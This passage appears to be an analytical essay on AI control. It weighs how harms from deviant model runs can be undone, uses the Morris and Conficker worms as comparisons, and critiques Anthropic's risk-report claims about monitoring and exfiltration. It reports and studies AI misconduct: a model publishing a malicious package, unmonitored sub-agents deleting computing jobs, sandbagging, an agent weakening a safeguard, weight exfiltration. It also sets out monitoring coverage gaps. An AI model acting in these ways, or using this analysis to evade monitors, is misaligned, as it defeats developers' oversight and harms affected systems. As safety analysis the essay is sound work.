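ρ includes all the later consequences of a decision, so even a ten-minute run can have an enormous ρ if it starts a copy of the model that nobody can stop. If defenders can reliably remove whatever a run leaves behind, ρ is much smaller. The slogan therefore applies only in high-stakes settings, because in low-stakes ones a single success is just another error whose cause retraining can address.

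The number of runs also matters here, because k counts the decisions the model makes in the time it takes to retrain it. If retraining takes a week and the model makes a million decisions a day, k is about 7 million. A developer that adds runs without retraining any faster can therefore turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one, even if no single decision becomes more dangerous.

Some proposals for showing that AI systems are safe depend on low stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) covers systems trained through debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a judge. Its safety case applies only when stakes are low, meaning that an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions. When stakes are high, its claim that the error rate will stay steady during use also fails, because the developer can no longer rely on further training to correct mistakes.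 According to the paper, the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition, but early advanced systems might meet it under careful conditions and do useful safety research.

Christiano doesn't treat low stakes as a guarantee of safety. A situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, even if no single change mattered much. That would be a serious danger, but a single successful run could not cause it.

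### What each kind of repair requires

Changes to a model's memory are the easiest effects to undo all at once. Redwood Research points out that if a model was well-behaved when its deployment began, the developer can nearly always reset it to its initial state by deleting the memory or, if training continued during deployment, returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The developer can do a full reset without knowing which note caused the trouble. To keep the useful notes, however, the developer must know when the harmful ones began, because a backup from last week would still contain a harmful note written two weeks ago.

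A reset doesn't remove what runs wrote elsewhere, such as in shared code or on websites, and later runs could pick up the same aim from there. It also restores the original model with whatever rare disposition produced the first harmful note, so the problem can recur. If the model was already misaligned when deployment began, returning it to its initial state doesn't make it safe.

Revoking login details is quick, and it works even if nobody knows how many copies exist, because the system stops accepting them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a case involving people rather than an AI. Contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models, which gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost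 all of the delay was in detection.

To revoke a run's access, defenders need to know which login details it obtained and what it did with them. If it created a second account, changing the first password leaves that account open. Revoking access also can't take back data that the run has already passed on.

Harmful code takes more tracing. Engineers must find out which version first contained it, which systems installed that version, and what else the code did there. PyPI withdrew Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but this did not clean the 15 computers that had already run it. If investigators had an independent 95 per cent chance of fully cleaning each one, they would have a 46 per cent chance of cleaning all 15.

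Cleaning 14 of 15 affected computers removes most of the problem if the code can't spread. But if it can spread, or if it gives an intruder a way back into the others, the one missed computer may undo the whole repair. Engineers who can't tell what a program changed can rebuild the affected systems from clean copies, but they still need to know which systems those are.

To undo data poisoning, the developer must identify the poisoned data and every model that learned from it, including models trained on an affected model's output. If the developer knows roughly when the data entered training, it can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without the suspect material. Training the finished model further costs less, but then it is harder to be sure that the flaw is gone, because the training might remove the behaviour only on the inputs that testers try. If the investigation is incomplete,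 the developer could also correct the main model but keep using a monitor trained on the same data.

The hardest success to undo is a copy of the model running outside the developer's systems. To stop it, the developer must find the computers running it and persuade their owners, or a government, to shut them down. The copy will probably have far less computing power than one inside the data centre, which may give defenders more time. Even if they stop every running copy, any stored weights can be used to start another, and the developer can't disable those weights from its own systems as it could a stolen password.

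### Two worms and their aftermath

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, show how much repair times can vary. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. The estimate is rough, but this single release clearly spread widely within a day. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes the next day, and administrators largely cleared it within days.

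The Morris worm was easy to notice because it infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed down or stopped working. It didn't keep a copy of itself on disk, so restarting a machine removed it, although the machine could be reinfected until someone fixed the flaw that let the worm in. Skilled administrators ran much of the internet at the time, and the worm had not destroyed their data. Even so, some sites disconnected from the network, which also cut them off from instructions for removing the worm.

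The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw it used. Estimates of its peak range from several million to about 15 million infected computers. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after defenders had moved to cut the worm off from its makers. If the peak was 10 million, infections had halved only about every 22 months.

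Defenders had a fix from the beginning, but they couldn't install it on other people's computers. Many owners didn't know their machines were infected, and the worm interfered with security updates. It could also spread through shared drives and USB sticks, so a missed machine could reinfect others.

Conficker nevertheless did much less harm than its reach made possible. A coalition of companies and researchers took control of many of the internet addresses from which infected machines would have fetched new instructions. This left the worm in place but made it much less useful to its makers. Defenders can therefore sometimes prevent serious harm without removing its source.

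Cutting off outside instructions may not stop a running copy of an AI model, because it can work out its next step without them. It could also change its methods when defenders respond, whereas the Morris worm could only follow the program its author had written. The makers of the Conficker worm released improved versions, but they had to write each one themselves.

### Anthropic's claims about reversible and irreversible threats

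Anthropic's August 2026 report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Claim 5.1 is that catastrophic harm from reversible threats is likely to be mitigated if the threats arise from use inside the company and from known or context-dependent misalignment. The claim excludes broad sandbagging, in which a model holds back effort across its safety work. The argument is that a model would make repeated attempts where monitors operate, at least one would be detected, and the threat would then be mitigated.

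The first link is doubtful for a run that deviated by accident, and the next two depend heavily on it. Suppose half of all attempts take place where monitors operate, and the monitors catch 57 per cent of those. Anthropic would then have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts, but only a 28 per cent chance of detecting a single attempt.

Monitoring also varied between parts of the company. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the monitor that checked a quarter of potentially impactful coding actions checked only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at the lower rate, it would take about 350 deviant runs to have an even chance of checking one. A long run may give the monitor several chances to sample it, though the sampled part might look harmless. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring.

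In the incident with unmonitored agents on sensitive computers, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started sub-agents that were also unmonitored, and people found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Without such records, attempts to trace what happened may fail even after the damage is obvious.

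A faulty safeguard can also hide its own failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's protections that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and took the company eleven months to notice. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records of what they would have flagged. No deviant run caused the gap, and Anthropic's later review found no evidence of worrying misuse.

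thezvi has a further objection to the detection link. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some kinds of misaligned behaviour, so a dangerous attempt would have to stand out from those. An agent that weakens a safeguard to finish its task might look like many others that bent a rule and left nothing behind.

After detecting an attempt, Anthropic must both prevent further attempts and find out whether an earlier one succeeded. Better containment may prevent further attempts without revealing a file that another run planted a month ago. If the file is on another organisation's server, as in the Medicare case, Anthropic also needs that organisation's help to remove it. The fourth link is therefore more demanding than the word "mitigate" suggests, though a developer with good records can search past runs for similar attempts.

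For an isolated success, repetition is the weakest of the four links. Anthropic can strengthen the others by extending its monitoring and keeping better records, but no safeguard can ensure that an accidental deviation recurs. Claim 5.1 is therefore more convincing as an argument about a recurring flaw than as an answer to the slogan.

Claim 5.3 covers irreversible threats from the same kinds of use and misalignment. According to the claim, irreversible harm would most likely come through exfiltration or a persistent rogue internal deployment, and Anthropic would detect either one and could act before catastrophic harm followed. Catching a second attempt helps less with these threats, because it doesn't undo a successful first one.

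The claim that these are the likely routes relies on Anthropic's broader view that its list of eight pathways is sufficient. thezvi rejects that view because dealing with eight dangers a company has thought of is weak evidence about one it hasn't. He thinks Anthropic would probably detect an internal deployment as the report defines it, but only because the definition is so demanding. A smaller deployment could escape notice and still copy the weights out.

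Mitigation after exfiltration is the weakest part of claim 5.3, because Anthropic cannot shut down the computers that an outside copy runs on. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent future models from exfiltrating themselves, and he rejects its argument that the harm would probably be mitigated if one did. He sees no reason to presume that the result of Model 2 getting out "would not be quite bad".

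He also asks how much of Anthropic's confidence comes from setting a high threshold for harm. Anthropic's April assessment prioritises increases in risk such as a rise of at least 50 per cent in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. By that standard, an escape that raised the likelihood from 10 to 14 per cent would fall short, even if nobody could ever recover the weights.
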